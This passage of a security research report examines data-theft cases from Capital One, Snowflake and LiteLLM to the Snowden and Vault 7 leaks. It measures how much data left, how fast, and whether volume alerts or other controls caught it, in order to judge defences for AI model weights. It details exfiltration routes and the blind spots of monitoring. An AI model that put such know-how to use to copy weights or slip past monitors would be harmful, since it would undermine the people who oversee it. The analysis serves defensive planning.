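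The Commissioner lists volume alerts on servers used to reach sensitive data among many measures that would have been reasonable for Medibank. The Commissioner argues that Medibank should have adopted all of these measures or an adequate combination, so the case does not rest on the missing alerts alone. Placing alerts on those servers makes technical sense because 10 gigabytes a day is easier to spot on one database server than in the traffic of a whole insurer.

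### Thefts that set off no alert

The largest theft by volume in this group was from South Staffordshire, a British water company. In July 2022 its staff noticed that their systems were running badly and found database exports that nobody had scheduled. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) traces the intrusion to a phishing email in September 2020. The intruder did nothing visible for 20 months, then began moving through the network on 17 May 2022.

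On 26 July the company found a ransom note claiming the theft of 5.5 terabytes. The intruder had tried and failed to distribute the note to staff. Between August and November, 4.121 terabytes of data appeared on the dark web. The gang may have exaggerated the theft or held some data back. The ICO gives no transfer dates. If all the published data left between 17 May and the discovery of the note, the average rate was at least 5 megabits per second. A transfer over a few nights would have required a much higher rate.

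In December 2021, an outside security team was watching only 5% of the company's systems, and the company kept few logs. Four terabytes of data, as much as the weights of some frontier models, left unnoticed, but with so little monitoring and logging in place, this is weak evidence against volume monitoring.

An outside consultant who looked into an attack on Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, made limited enquiries and wrongly concluded that no data had been taken, according to the law firm Allens. The company relied on this assessment and had not yet told the people affected when, in June 2022, the government's cyber security centre reported finding 86 gigabytes of the company's data on the dark web.

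### How fast the data left and what the alerts achieved

Rates marked "at least" are based on the longest transfer time the evidence allows. For the British Library, the calculation also assumes that the transfer started at 1.30 a.m.

| Case | Volume | Transfer window | Average rate | Alerts before the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Library | 440 GB | Up to 6 hours | At least 160 Mbit/s | Acted on, then cleared |
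| Capita | 973 GB | Up to 1 day | At least 90 Mbit/s | Acted on too late |
| Genea | 940.7 GB | Up to 1 day | At least 87 Mbit/s | Unclear, noticed the same day |
| Colonial Pipeline | Nearly 100 GB | 2 hours | About 110 Mbit/s | None reported |
| Medibank | 520 GB | About 49 days | About 1 Mbit/s | Not acted on |
| South Staffordshire | 4.1 TB | Up to 70 days | At least 5 Mbit/s | No alert recorded |

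The British Library case doesn't fit neatly under "acted on too late" because staff responded the same night. They took several sensible steps but decided that the danger had passed. Capita's first response came far too late. Its second was much larger and came before the data was taken, but it didn't prevent the theft.

All the alerts with a known cause in these cases concerned malware, logins or tampering with files. No published account describes an alert triggered by outgoing volume during the transfer. Yet at both the British Library and Medibank, someone later found the theft in the traffic data. What they lacked was a volume threshold that would alert someone or block the transfer automatically.

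Response time would matter differently for model weights, because a partial copy of a model will not run. At the minimum rate in the Capita theft, a thief would copy about 40 gigabytes in an hour, or 4% of a one-terabyte model. A company that cut the connection within Capita's one-hour target would therefore stop the thief from getting a working model, but in 58 hours the thief could copy the whole model twice.

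## Thefts from cloud data platforms: Capital One, Snowflake and later cases

Capita's and Medibank's data left through networks the companies ran themselves, where a device could have measured how much was leaving. Many organisations now keep their largest collections of data on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A thief with a working password or key can download the data directly from the provider's data centre. The data doesn't pass through the customer's offices, so a monitor on the office connection would not record the theft.

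The requests also look ordinary, because a thief using an analyst's password downloads a table with the same command the analyst would use. Only the circumstances differ, such as the address the request comes from, the hour, the amount of data, or whether the account has opened that table before.

Cloud storage also helps defenders, because every request passes through the provider's software, which can record who asked for what and when. Intruders have a harder time wiping those records than Rhysida had wiping the British Library's servers. If the customer has kept logging switched on, investigators can often list exactly which files a thief copied instead of estimating from what the thief could reach.

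### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, a US bank that specialises in credit cards, stored its card applications on rented servers. Joel Martini, the FBI agent on the case, described the theft in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), relying heavily on the bank's logs. He did not name the cloud provider, but the email that exposed the theft mentioned S3, Amazon's storage service.

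A misconfigured firewall let outsiders run commands on one of the servers. The thief used three commands. The first obtained the credentials of an account belonging to the firewall software. The second used that account to list the bank's storage folders, more than 700 of them. The third copied the contents of the folders that the account had permission to read. The requests to the storage system carried valid credentials, so there was no technical basis for rejecting them.

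| Date (2019) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone using a service that hides a user's location tries to reach the data |
| 22 March | The firewall account lists the folders several times and copies data, including card applications |
| 21 April | The account lists the folders again, and a file with the commands and the list goes onto GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| 26–27 June | A user called "erratic" posts a list of stolen files in a chat channel |
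| 17 July | A stranger emails Capital One about the GitHub file |
| 19 July | Capital One establishes that there was an intrusion |
| 29 July | FBI agents arrest Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle |

The copying that Martini describes took place on or about 22 March, 117 days before the email. Nearly 30 gigabytes of data were copied, according to Krebs on Security (2019), and the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. That is around 280 bytes per person, well under the kilobyte assumed earlier for the OPM and SingHealth records, but still plausible because at least one of the stolen files was in a compressed format for large tables. The transfer would average 2.8 megabits per second if spread over 24 hours, and would take four minutes on a one-gigabit line.

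Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's email. The sender had found the file on GitHub, at an address that contained Thompson's full name, and offered to help track down whoever was responsible. The bank had an email address for such reports, which probably saved some time. It confirmed the intrusion two days later and then contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Paige Thompson*.

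The bank's logs had held the evidence since March. They recorded the listing command of 21 April with a timestamp that matched the GitHub file. They also showed that the listing commands of 22 March had come through what Martini believed to be Tor, a network of relays that conceals where a connection comes from. Some of that day's copying commands had come from an address controlled by IPredator, which sells a service for hiding a user's location. Capital One told the FBI that the firewall account did not normally list folders. An alert on that command would therefore have gone off on 22 March, whereas an alert on volume would have had to pick out 30 gigabytes in the traffic of a large bank. It is much easier to identify the right rule after a theft, because a bank has thousands of accounts, each with its own normal behaviour, and someone has to have written a rule for the relevant one beforehand.

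Capital One's data was also a small part of what Thompson held. In August 2019 prosecutors told the court that servers seized from Thompson's bedroom contained "multiple terabytes" stolen from more than 30 other organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Capital One hacker may have stolen data from 30+ other companies* (2019). If that means at least two terabytes, the bank's share was 1.5% or less. In Martini's account, the trail to Thompson began with the GitHub file, not with an alarm at any of these organisations.

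### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake runs databases in the cloud for other companies. In 2024 a small group logged in to the accounts of about 165 of its customers and copied their data. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the logins to passwords that malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake, so the thieves did not need to break into Snowflake itself. Some of the passwords were several years old, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity. Medibank's intruder had gained access in much the same way two years earlier.

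According to CyberScoop, Mandiant's earliest evidence of the campaign dates from 14 April 2024. On 19 April it began investigating some stolen data without knowing which database the data had come from. By 14 May it had identified several affected Snowflake customers, and on 22 May it and Snowflake notified the police. Mandiant took 25 days to trace the stolen data back to the platform, and in that time the thieves could go on logging in to other customers' accounts.

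The start date is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* dates the thefts from February to October 2024, starting two months before Mandiant's first evidence. But the same press release quotes an official who said the main defendant was arrested six months after the breaches began. The arrest was at the end of October, which suggests the breaches began in late April. Prosecutors may have found earlier break-ins that Mandiant missed, or dated the conspiracy from its preparations.

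The Justice Department describes the volume only as billions of customer records and "terabytes of information". If the total was ten terabytes, the average affected Snowflake customer lost about 60 gigabytes, only twice as much as Capital One. There were probably a few very large thefts and many small ones.

The theft from the telephone company AT&T was probably one of the large ones by volume. The thieves took call and text records of more than 100 million customers, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). The records included phone numbers, times and durations, but not the content of calls or messages. Nobody has published their size in bytes. At 50 bytes per record, a thousand records per customer would come to five terabytes before compression, as much as the weights of a large AI model, and a hundred records per customer would come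 to half a terabyte.

The circulating figure of about 560 million Ticketmaster users is best treated as a claim. Antipov (2026) repeats it in the Russian trade press, in *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов*. The Justice Department counts at least 100 million individuals among the customers of all the victims, a minimum that neither confirms the Ticketmaster figure nor rules it out. There is better evidence that thieves got into Ticketmaster's account. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* lists the company and the bank Santander among the customers compromised in the campaign Mandiant described.

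The victim count has become firmer over time. In June 2024 the press reported that as many as 165 companies were "potentially exposed". By the guilty plea two years later, prosecutors put the number at "at least 165".

Three men have faced charges over the thefts:

- Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The court set his sentencing for 27 October, with a minimum of two years in prison. The group had collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies had lost over $9.5 million.
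- Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier stationed in South Korea at the time, received 70 months in prison on 25 September 2026 and must repay $294,978, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). In October 2024 he had boasted of holding the records of "tens of millions" of AT&T customers, which for once was less than the real number.
- John Binns, an American whom a grand jury indicted with Moucka in October 2024, is out of reach. Sources close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that he had left a Turkish prison and obtained Turkish citizenship, which would prevent his extradition.

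Snowflake has since made multi-factor authentication mandatory on all accounts, which would have stopped most of these logins. It does not limit how much data an intruder can take after getting past it.

### The LiteLLM theft, 2026

LiteLLM is a free program that lets software send requests to more than a hundred AI models in a single format. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it. The group gained access through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws, which LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated build system. A compromised version of Trivy stole the token needed to publish new LiteLLM releases, according to the security firm Hudson Rock in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026).

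The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes. On any machine that had installed one, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It then collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials that could be used to enter cloud platforms. Most of the victims' other data stayed where it was.

In August, press reports described terabytes of leaked data, but only a fraction of a terabyte has been confirmed. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that Hudson Rock had examined a file of 195 terabytes and released a 153-gigabyte archive. Hudson Rock's own report describes the archive of 433,909 files but doesn't mention 195 terabytes. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) credits the 195-terabyte figure to a different researcher.

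The average file size is also evidence against the 195-terabyte figure. At that total, the files in the archive would average about 450 megabytes each, far too large for lists of settings and passwords. A total of 153 gigabytes gives a reasonable average of 350 kilobytes. Compression cannot explain the gap, since it would have to shrink the data more than a thousandfold. There may be a much larger collection that nobody has described in detail, or someone may have confused gigabytes with terabytes.

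The victim counts need similar care. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 of the files to 2,488 company domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco. Another security firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) noted that CloudSEK itself presented these numbers as reconstructed estimates of exposure that need independent verification. CloudSEK's number of pipelines is almost identical to the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it may have counted each file as a separate pipeline, although one pipeline can leave a file each time it runs. The number of organisations is more reliable because both firms arrived at roughly the same figure.

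By Hudson Rock's figures, the average identified organisation lost 48 files, or about 17 megabytes compressed. No workable limit on outgoing volume would catch a theft that small, but one key of a few dozen characters can open a store that holds terabytes. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the keys nearly five months after the theft and found that they still worked, even though the organisation insisted that it had replaced them. The FBI had warned on 2 July that the thieves would probably use stolen credentials long after the original attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

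Thieves can also move quickly. In October 2026 a different attack on LiteLLM spread another malicious version. Within about four and a half hours of its upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). A company that protects large files by monitoring the volume of data transferred has to monitor the storage that the key opens, because it is unlikely to detect the theft of the key itself.

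### Employee directories offered for sale, 2026

From the end of July 2026, a seller calling himself TheHatman offered what he said were about 3.6 million employee records on criminal forums. He said he had used stolen credentials to download them from large companies' Microsoft cloud accounts (Azure tenants). Abdullahi (2026), in *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies*, noted that no one had confirmed a breach. By the seller's count, the largest sets were 1.7 million records from McDonald's, 800,000 from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and 425,000 from Vodafone.

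A sample of 8,000 rows from the alleged McDonald's theft looks genuine. Analysts at Ransomnews found that its fields matched a standard export from Entra ID, the Microsoft service that stores a company's list of users, and that its email domains belonged to McDonald's. It also had the cut-off job titles and garbled characters common in such exports. But SC Media's *McDonald's employee records allegedly stolen from Azure* (2026) reports that the sample had no dates and was less than half a percent of the claimed total, so the age and extent of the data could not be checked.

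Two of the companies dispute that anything new happened. The clothing retailer Gap found no sign of an intrusion and described the data as several years old. TCS told India's National Stock Exchange that its records appeared to be more than four years old. TechRadar's *Millions of stolen records allegedly dumped online by mystery "Hatman" hacker* reports these statements alongside the view of Hudson Rock, which thought the data "likely highly authentic" and suspected that the hacker used passwords stolen by malware. Both sides could be right, because authentic data can also be old. Companies have an obvious interest in calling leaked data old, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the dates are missing.

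If the sales reflect recent thefts, the files were small. At one kilobyte per record, all 3.6 million records would fit into 3.6 gigabytes. In November, Okunytė (2026) reported a separate breach of Microsoft itself in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*. That breach exposed information about customers' Entra accounts and administrators' email addresses.

### What usage and billing records could have shown

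Cloud providers usually charge for data sent out to the internet, so a large theft can add a charge to the victim's bill, but the charge is small. At an assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte, the Capital One theft would have added $3 to the bank's bill. A thief who copied a one-terabyte AI model would add $100 to the bill of a developer that spends millions on computing. The bill may also arrive weeks later and show the charge only as part of a monthly total.

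Some copying may not appear as a transfer charge, because providers often charge nothing for moving data between two of their own services in the same region. A thief who rents storage from the victim's provider could first copy the files there at the speed of the provider's internal network, then download them later. This is a serious gap for model weights, because a cap on what a developer's own servers send to the internet would not cover a copy made directly by the storage system, unless the developer had also restricted which accounts could receive copies.

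Detailed usage records are more promising than bills because they show each account's activity separately. If a reporting account that normally reads two gigabytes a day read 500 one night, the company's total traffic might rise by only a few percent, but the account's would rise 250-fold. An alert for such jumps would have had a fair chance of catching a bulk download from a Snowflake database, or a single account exporting 1.7 million directory entries, but would not have caught the LiteLLM malware.

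A customer knows its own normal activity, as SingHealth's administrators did, and a provider rarely does. But only the provider can compare activity across customers. A group working its way through 165 companies may well reuse the same addresses or tools, and the provider might notice a pattern that no single victim could see.

### The alerts at the European Commission, 2026

One cloud theft did set off alarms, including for traffic volume. The European Commission, which hosts its public websites on Amazon's cloud, had been using the compromised version of Trivy. On 19 March 2026 a thief used the scanner to obtain a key with control over several of the Commission's Amazon accounts, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The thief searched for more credentials the same day and attached a new access key to an existing user to avoid notice.

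On 24 March the Commission's security operations centre received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account compromise and an abnormal increase in network traffic. By the next day the Commission had secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. It shut out the thief six days after the key was stolen, whereas Capital One took nearly four months to discover its intrusion.

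The data still got out, and on 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published 91.7 gigabytes of compressed files (340 gigabytes uncompressed) from websites belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. If the data left in compressed form over the whole six days, the average rate was only 1.4 megabits per second. The traffic alert suggests a faster burst, but CERT-EU gives no transfer times. The response may have come after the last file had gone, or it may have stopped a larger theft. The stolen key could have given access to other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that the thief had reached them.

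It is also unclear how much the traffic alert contributed, since it came with two others that might have been enough by themselves. CERT-EU does not say whether Amazon's tools or the Commission's own produced the alerts. If the tools were Amazon's, a provider's alert detected this theft, though too late to stop the data from being taken. Capital One found out from a stranger's email, Mandiant's Snowflake investigation began with data already stolen, and the theft of the Azure directories was discovered when someone tried to sell them.

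## Insider leaks from classified networks, from Manning to the Discord documents

The cloud thefts all crossed the internet, so a network monitor could in principle have measured their volume. Between 2010 and 2023, five Americans with security clearances took secrets from government networks closed to the public internet. They carried the material out on discs, drives or paper, or retyped it elsewhere. Monitors on the agencies' internet connections would not have recorded any of this, however low their thresholds.

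These leaks test whether an organisation limits copying onto portable media, records what each user opens, and notices large movements of data between its own machines. They matter for model weights because an upload limit restricts only transfers over the network, and a thief may be able to carry the weights out on a drive.

### What court records and damage assessments can establish

Court records are good evidence of how a leaker worked and how investigators identified them. Agents describe the investigation under oath and list what they seized, and the defence can challenge both. The records are weaker evidence of how much was taken, because keeping or passing on secret documents is a crime whatever the amount. Prosecutors need to prove their case for only a handful of documents, so nobody may ever test the total they mention.

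Official damage assessments are a poor measure of how much was stolen because they tend to err upwards. An agency that wrongly believes a secret is safe may lose an operation or a source, so it has good reason to assume that the leaker took everything within reach.

| Leak | Reported amount | Period of copying | Way out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | 251,287 cables (1.6 GB) and two sets of war reports | About two weeks for the war reports | Disc and memory card | An informant |
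| Snowden | Up to 1.5 million documents | About 10 months | Portable media | News reports |
| Martin | 50 TB, later revised down | About two decades | Paper and digital media | Odd Twitter messages |
| Vault 7 | 180 GB to 34 TB | Spring 2016 | Probably a drive | WikiLeaks' announcement |
| Discord | No figure in bytes | Months in 2022–2023 | Retyped text and photographs | The documents spread online |

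### Manning, 2010

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, told a military court how she had copied two large sets of war reports (*Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning 2013). Some of the statement is self-serving, such as her claim that she first made the copies only as backups. But she had little reason to invent incriminating details about how she did the copying.

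The analysts' laptops often crashed and their network was slow, so the army had trained Manning to keep backups. In late December 2009 she began exporting reports of incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan, a month's worth at a time, while she did other work. Exporting each country's reports took about a week. She compressed the reports to fit on one rewritable disc, using a free program she had downloaded on an unclassified network and carried across on another disc. Then she labelled the disc and left it in a conference room for anyone to use.

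On 8 January 2010 Manning put the disc of reports in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out at the end of her shift. She copied it to her own laptop and returned it the next day. Later she moved the reports to her camera's memory card and flew home on leave. She tried the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* before turning to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

An alert on disc-writing would have been little help, because analysts wrote discs all the time. By Manning's account, nothing stopped an analyst from carrying a disc of secret reports out of the room in a pocket. Limiting who could write discs, or checking people at the door, would have had a better chance of preventing the theft.

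Her best-known leak, the US embassy cables, was also small in bytes. *#cablegate*, a report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, gives the total as 251,287 cables and 261 million words, seven times the size of the Iraq war logs. According to *Guardian brokers third major Wikileaks release* (Ponsford, 2010), a reporter received the cables on a memory stick as 1.6 gigabytes of text. The two figures are consistent, since they imply about six bytes per word, as expected for plain English. The cables were roughly the size estimated earlier for the SingHealth records, and would fit on one CD if compressed to a third of that size.

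The army arrested Manning in May 2010, more than four months after the disc left the building. It had learned of the leak through the hacker Adrian Lamo, according to *U.S. Diplomatic Cables Leak / Cablegate*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture.

### Snowden, 2012–2013

Edward Snowden looked after computers in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The most detailed official account of what he did is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee was openly hostile to Snowden and did not interview him or his colleagues. Its technical findings are more reliable than its views on his character because they drew on the NSA's forensic work.

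Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 with two programs that automatically fetch long lists of files. Both were available to administrators on the network. When web pages were numbered in sequence, he wrote short scripts to go through them. He then searched colleagues' personal drives and asked several of them for their credentials, which gave him files his own account could not open.

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. This is more direct evidence about volume monitoring than the OPM or Equifax breaches provide. The committee does not give the NSA's threshold, but almost any threshold high enough to let an administrator work would fail for the same reason.

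Snowden first gathered the files on his personal network drive, a form of staging. Sometime in 2012, another administrator noticed that the drive was using far more space than most people's and asked Snowden what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his job and went on copying.

In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a desktop machine of a kind the NSA was using as a stopgap while it moved staff to simple terminals. The committee describes this set-up as a loophole, but censors removed the details from the public version. Snowden evidently depended on it, because after he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in March 2013, he had no such machine at his new desk and drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours.

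Edward Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, claiming he needed medical leave. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, when the leave had run out, and reported him to NSA security on 5 June. *The Guardian* published the first story from his documents the same day.

### How many documents Snowden took

In December 2013 the television programme *60 Minutes* put the number of stolen documents at 1.7 million. The Register (2015) reported that, according to memos released that year, the figure had come from talking points written for politicians. The memos also put the number of military files at 900,000.

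Keith Alexander, who had just retired as head of the NSA, was more careful in a 2014 interview. He thought nobody really knew what Snowden had taken. What the agency could count accurately was "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the files, quoted this in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) and called the 1.7 million "a pure fabrication". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, also retreated that year. He said that Snowden had been unable to take many of the files he looked at, according to Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take?*

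Two years later the House committee wrote that Snowden had "removed" more than 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones from an army message system. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), a post on a national-security blog, objects that the 1.5 million covers what Snowden touched and downloaded. It adds that Congress wanted the largest possible number while seeking money for the Defense Department to deal with the leak.

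Greenwald overstated his case, because Alexander's remark implies that the NSA had logs supporting a count of over a million. But those logs seem to cover copying within the network, and it is much less clear how many of the files left the building. The committee had two more years of forensic work than Alexander did, and may have seen evidence on this that is still secret. On the public evidence, 1.5 million is best treated as an upper limit.

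Snowden took at least as many documents as he gave to journalists, which Alexander estimated at 50,000 to 200,000, according to iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*. The total he took could therefore lie anywhere in a thirtyfold range, even though the NSA kept far better logs than the CIA did in the Vault 7 case.

### Harold Martin, late 1990s to 2016

Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors at several government agencies, including the NSA. He admitted taking home secret documents, on paper and in digital form, from the late 1990s until August 2016 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*).

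The press often gives the size of Martin's theft as 50 terabytes. The number comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), in which prosecutors argued that he should stay in jail before his trial. They wrote that agents had seized six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices containing "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information". That figure covers everything on the devices, and prosecutors acknowledged that officials had yet to work out where the information came from and how much of it was secret. Much of the data may have been Martin's own, because he was studying for a doctorate in information security and used virtual machines, whose files are often very large.

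By his sentencing in July 2019, officials had revised the estimate "significantly downward", according to US Attorney Robert Hur (Associated Press, 2019). The press release from Hur's office on the sentence mentions "a vast quantity" of secret information but gives no figure in terabytes. The 50-terabyte estimate should not count as the volume of a theft.

Even if the 50-terabyte figure is accurate, it averages about 7 gigabytes a day over 20 years, which would fit on two DVDs. The actual rate must have been uneven, since an ordinary hard drive in the late 1990s held only a few gigabytes.

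Martin gave the most direct account of his method to the agents who searched his house, telling them exactly how he had taken the material. Because they had not read him his rights, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland barred prosecutors from using his statements in *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2018).

Martin was discovered almost by accident. In August 2016, hours before a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools online, a Twitter account named HAL_999999999 sent messages to Kaspersky, a Russian security company, asking for a meeting and adding "shelf life, three weeks". Kaspersky's researchers worked out who Martin was and told the NSA. The account of Kaspersky's role comes from two unnamed people cited in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest*, but it fits the court's account of the messages. Monitoring helped only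 after investigators had Martin's name, when records from his government computer showed that he received notifications for the same Twitter account.

Prosecutors never accused Harold Martin of giving the documents he stole to anyone. His defence presented him as a hoarder, according to KUNR's *Ex-NSA Contractor Who Stole Top Secret Documents Is Sentenced To 9 Years* (2019). The suspicion that led to his arrest may have been wrong, and without it he might have kept taking documents for years.

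### Vault 7, 2016

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The agency had not known that anything was missing. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016, about a year earlier.

The data came from DevLAN, the network where staff wrote the tools. It had no monitoring of user activity and no robust audit of its servers. Users shared administrators' passwords, could open old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on removable media. The public parts of the report do not identify how the data was taken out, but the lack of controls on removable media makes a portable drive likely. DevLAN met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet,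 "we might still be unaware of the loss".

Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* reported that a first jury could not agree on the most serious charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, though he has maintained his innocence. The verdict established in court that he took the data, but it did not narrow down how much.

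The CIA's upper figure, 34 terabytes, is about 190 times its lower one, 180 gigabytes. A range this wide means that the agency had no usable record of the copying. At an assumed 100 megabytes per second, copying the smaller amount to a drive takes half an hour, and copying the larger takes nearly four days. A record of when someone connected and removed a drive, or of how much traffic passed between the server and the thief's computer, would probably have ruled out one end of the range. In the South Staffordshire theft, by comparison, the gang's claim was only a third larger than the amount that later appeared on the dark web.

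The public parts of the report don't explain how the task force arrived at either figure. The lower figure may be the data that WikiLeaks demonstrably had, and the upper figure everything the thief could reach. If so, the range reflects the amount of data stored on the network more than the amount stolen. The task force wrote of "educated assumptions", made partly because the network lacked effective monitoring.

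Uncertainty on this scale would leave an AI company unable to tell whether a complete set of model weights had been stolen. The lower figure is less than a fifth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the upper figure is the size of 34 complete copies.

The task force also judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools. It gave three reasons: the folder was better protected, WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones that were easier to use, and the folder's size of several terabytes "made it harder to export". The third reason is the weakest. Anyone could buy a drive of that size in 2016, and a thief who found several terabytes hard to export would probably not have left with 34.

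Officials often convert such volumes into pages, which makes them harder to compare. The CIA's figures imply about 64,000 pages per gigabyte, while the prosecutors in Martin's case used 10,000. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, a defence intelligence official told Congress that Snowden's documents would make a pile more than three miles high. That is around 48 million sheets of ordinary paper, or three-quarters of a terabyte at the CIA's rate and nearly five terabytes at the prosecutors'.

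### The Discord documents, 2022–2023

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secrets for months with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The charges against him included sharing rewritten passages of secret documents (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*). He also posted photographs of documents.

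Someone can read a page on a secure screen, remember the substance and type it out at home without causing an unusual volume of data transfer on the secure network. The rewritten page takes up a few kilobytes. Martin had done something similar on paper. Agents found a top-secret email in his car with handwritten notes on the back describing the NSA's computer systems.

The air force opened its investigation in April 2023, after the documents had spread from the closed group to Twitter and other sites, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. The air force's inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit already knew of as many as four instances of "questionable activity", and that a few had a more complete picture. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that they neither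 stopped him nor passed their concerns above the squadron. According to Benjamin, some kept quiet on purpose.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* describes the inspector general's inquiry into the unit, which was separate from the criminal case. Its findings are therefore better evidence about supervision than about how much Teixeira took. The unit's failure to act resembles Capita's neglect of an alert, except that here people had made the observations themselves. The CIA's task force likewise blamed its own agency for failing to act on warning signs about staff with access to secrets.

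### What the agencies changed

The House committee believed that three fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of bulk-download programs, disabled removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it, and required two people for any transfer to a disc or drive, all without measuring how much data was copied.

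After the leak, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called "Secure the Net", which included the two-person rule for removable media. Many were unfinished in July 2014, more than a year after the first news stories, and four were still open in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully installed technology to oversee users with special privileges and had not effectively reduced their number. Martin was still taking documents home during these three years, including some dated 2016. However, he also worked for other agencies, and the improvements may not have covered every place he took documents from.

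The CIA had already seen such leaks at other agencies. Its task force conceded that the agency had moved "too slowly" to install safeguards it knew were necessary on specialist networks such as DevLAN. The task force's report recommended dividing up the most sensitive tools so that fewer people could reach all of them. Senator Ron Wyden, who received an excerpt of the report after it appeared in court filings, argued that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the government's basic security rules.

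The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to a colonel, for failures in their duties. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* adds that the colonel lost command of the wing. Such punishment gives people in other units a reason to report a colleague, which matters most for leaks too small for automated monitoring to detect.

Model weights are too large for an insider to memorize or carry out on paper, but they can fit on a drive. At the CIA's ratio of pages to data, a one-terabyte model would fill 64 million pages. Manning carried the reports on a camera's memory card, and a card of the same shape can now hold a terabyte. Copying that much data at 100 megabytes per second takes less than three hours.

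Rules on removable media should be easier to enforce for weights than for documents, because hardly anyone at an AI company needs to carry terabytes out of the building. Alerts on copying inside the network are less promising, because the engineers who move weights between machines for their work are also best placed to steal them. Using alerts to tell theft from work would be as hard as it was for the NSA with Snowden. Requiring a second person to approve each copy would avoid that problem, provided that person checks where the copy is going.

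## State cyber-espionage: volumes and years of access

An intelligence service that breaks in from abroad has to send what it steals over a network, whereas Manning could carry data out on a disc. Monitoring the volume of outgoing data could in principle detect the theft, but a spy, unlike a ransomware gang, can spread the transfer over a year. The volumes stolen are also harder to establish, because a spy publishes nothing and the victim may discover the intrusion only after the evidence has gone.

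### How outsiders measure a spy's haul

Victims of espionage seldom have traffic records that show the theft. *APT1: Exposing One of China's Cyber Espionage Units*, a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant, explains why. The intruders it studied deleted their compressed archives after sending them, and ordinary use of the computers overwrote the remaining traces. Victims' existing monitoring "rarely records or identifies the data theft". Investigators often arrived long after the theft, and some victims cared more about securing the network again than about finding out what they had lost.

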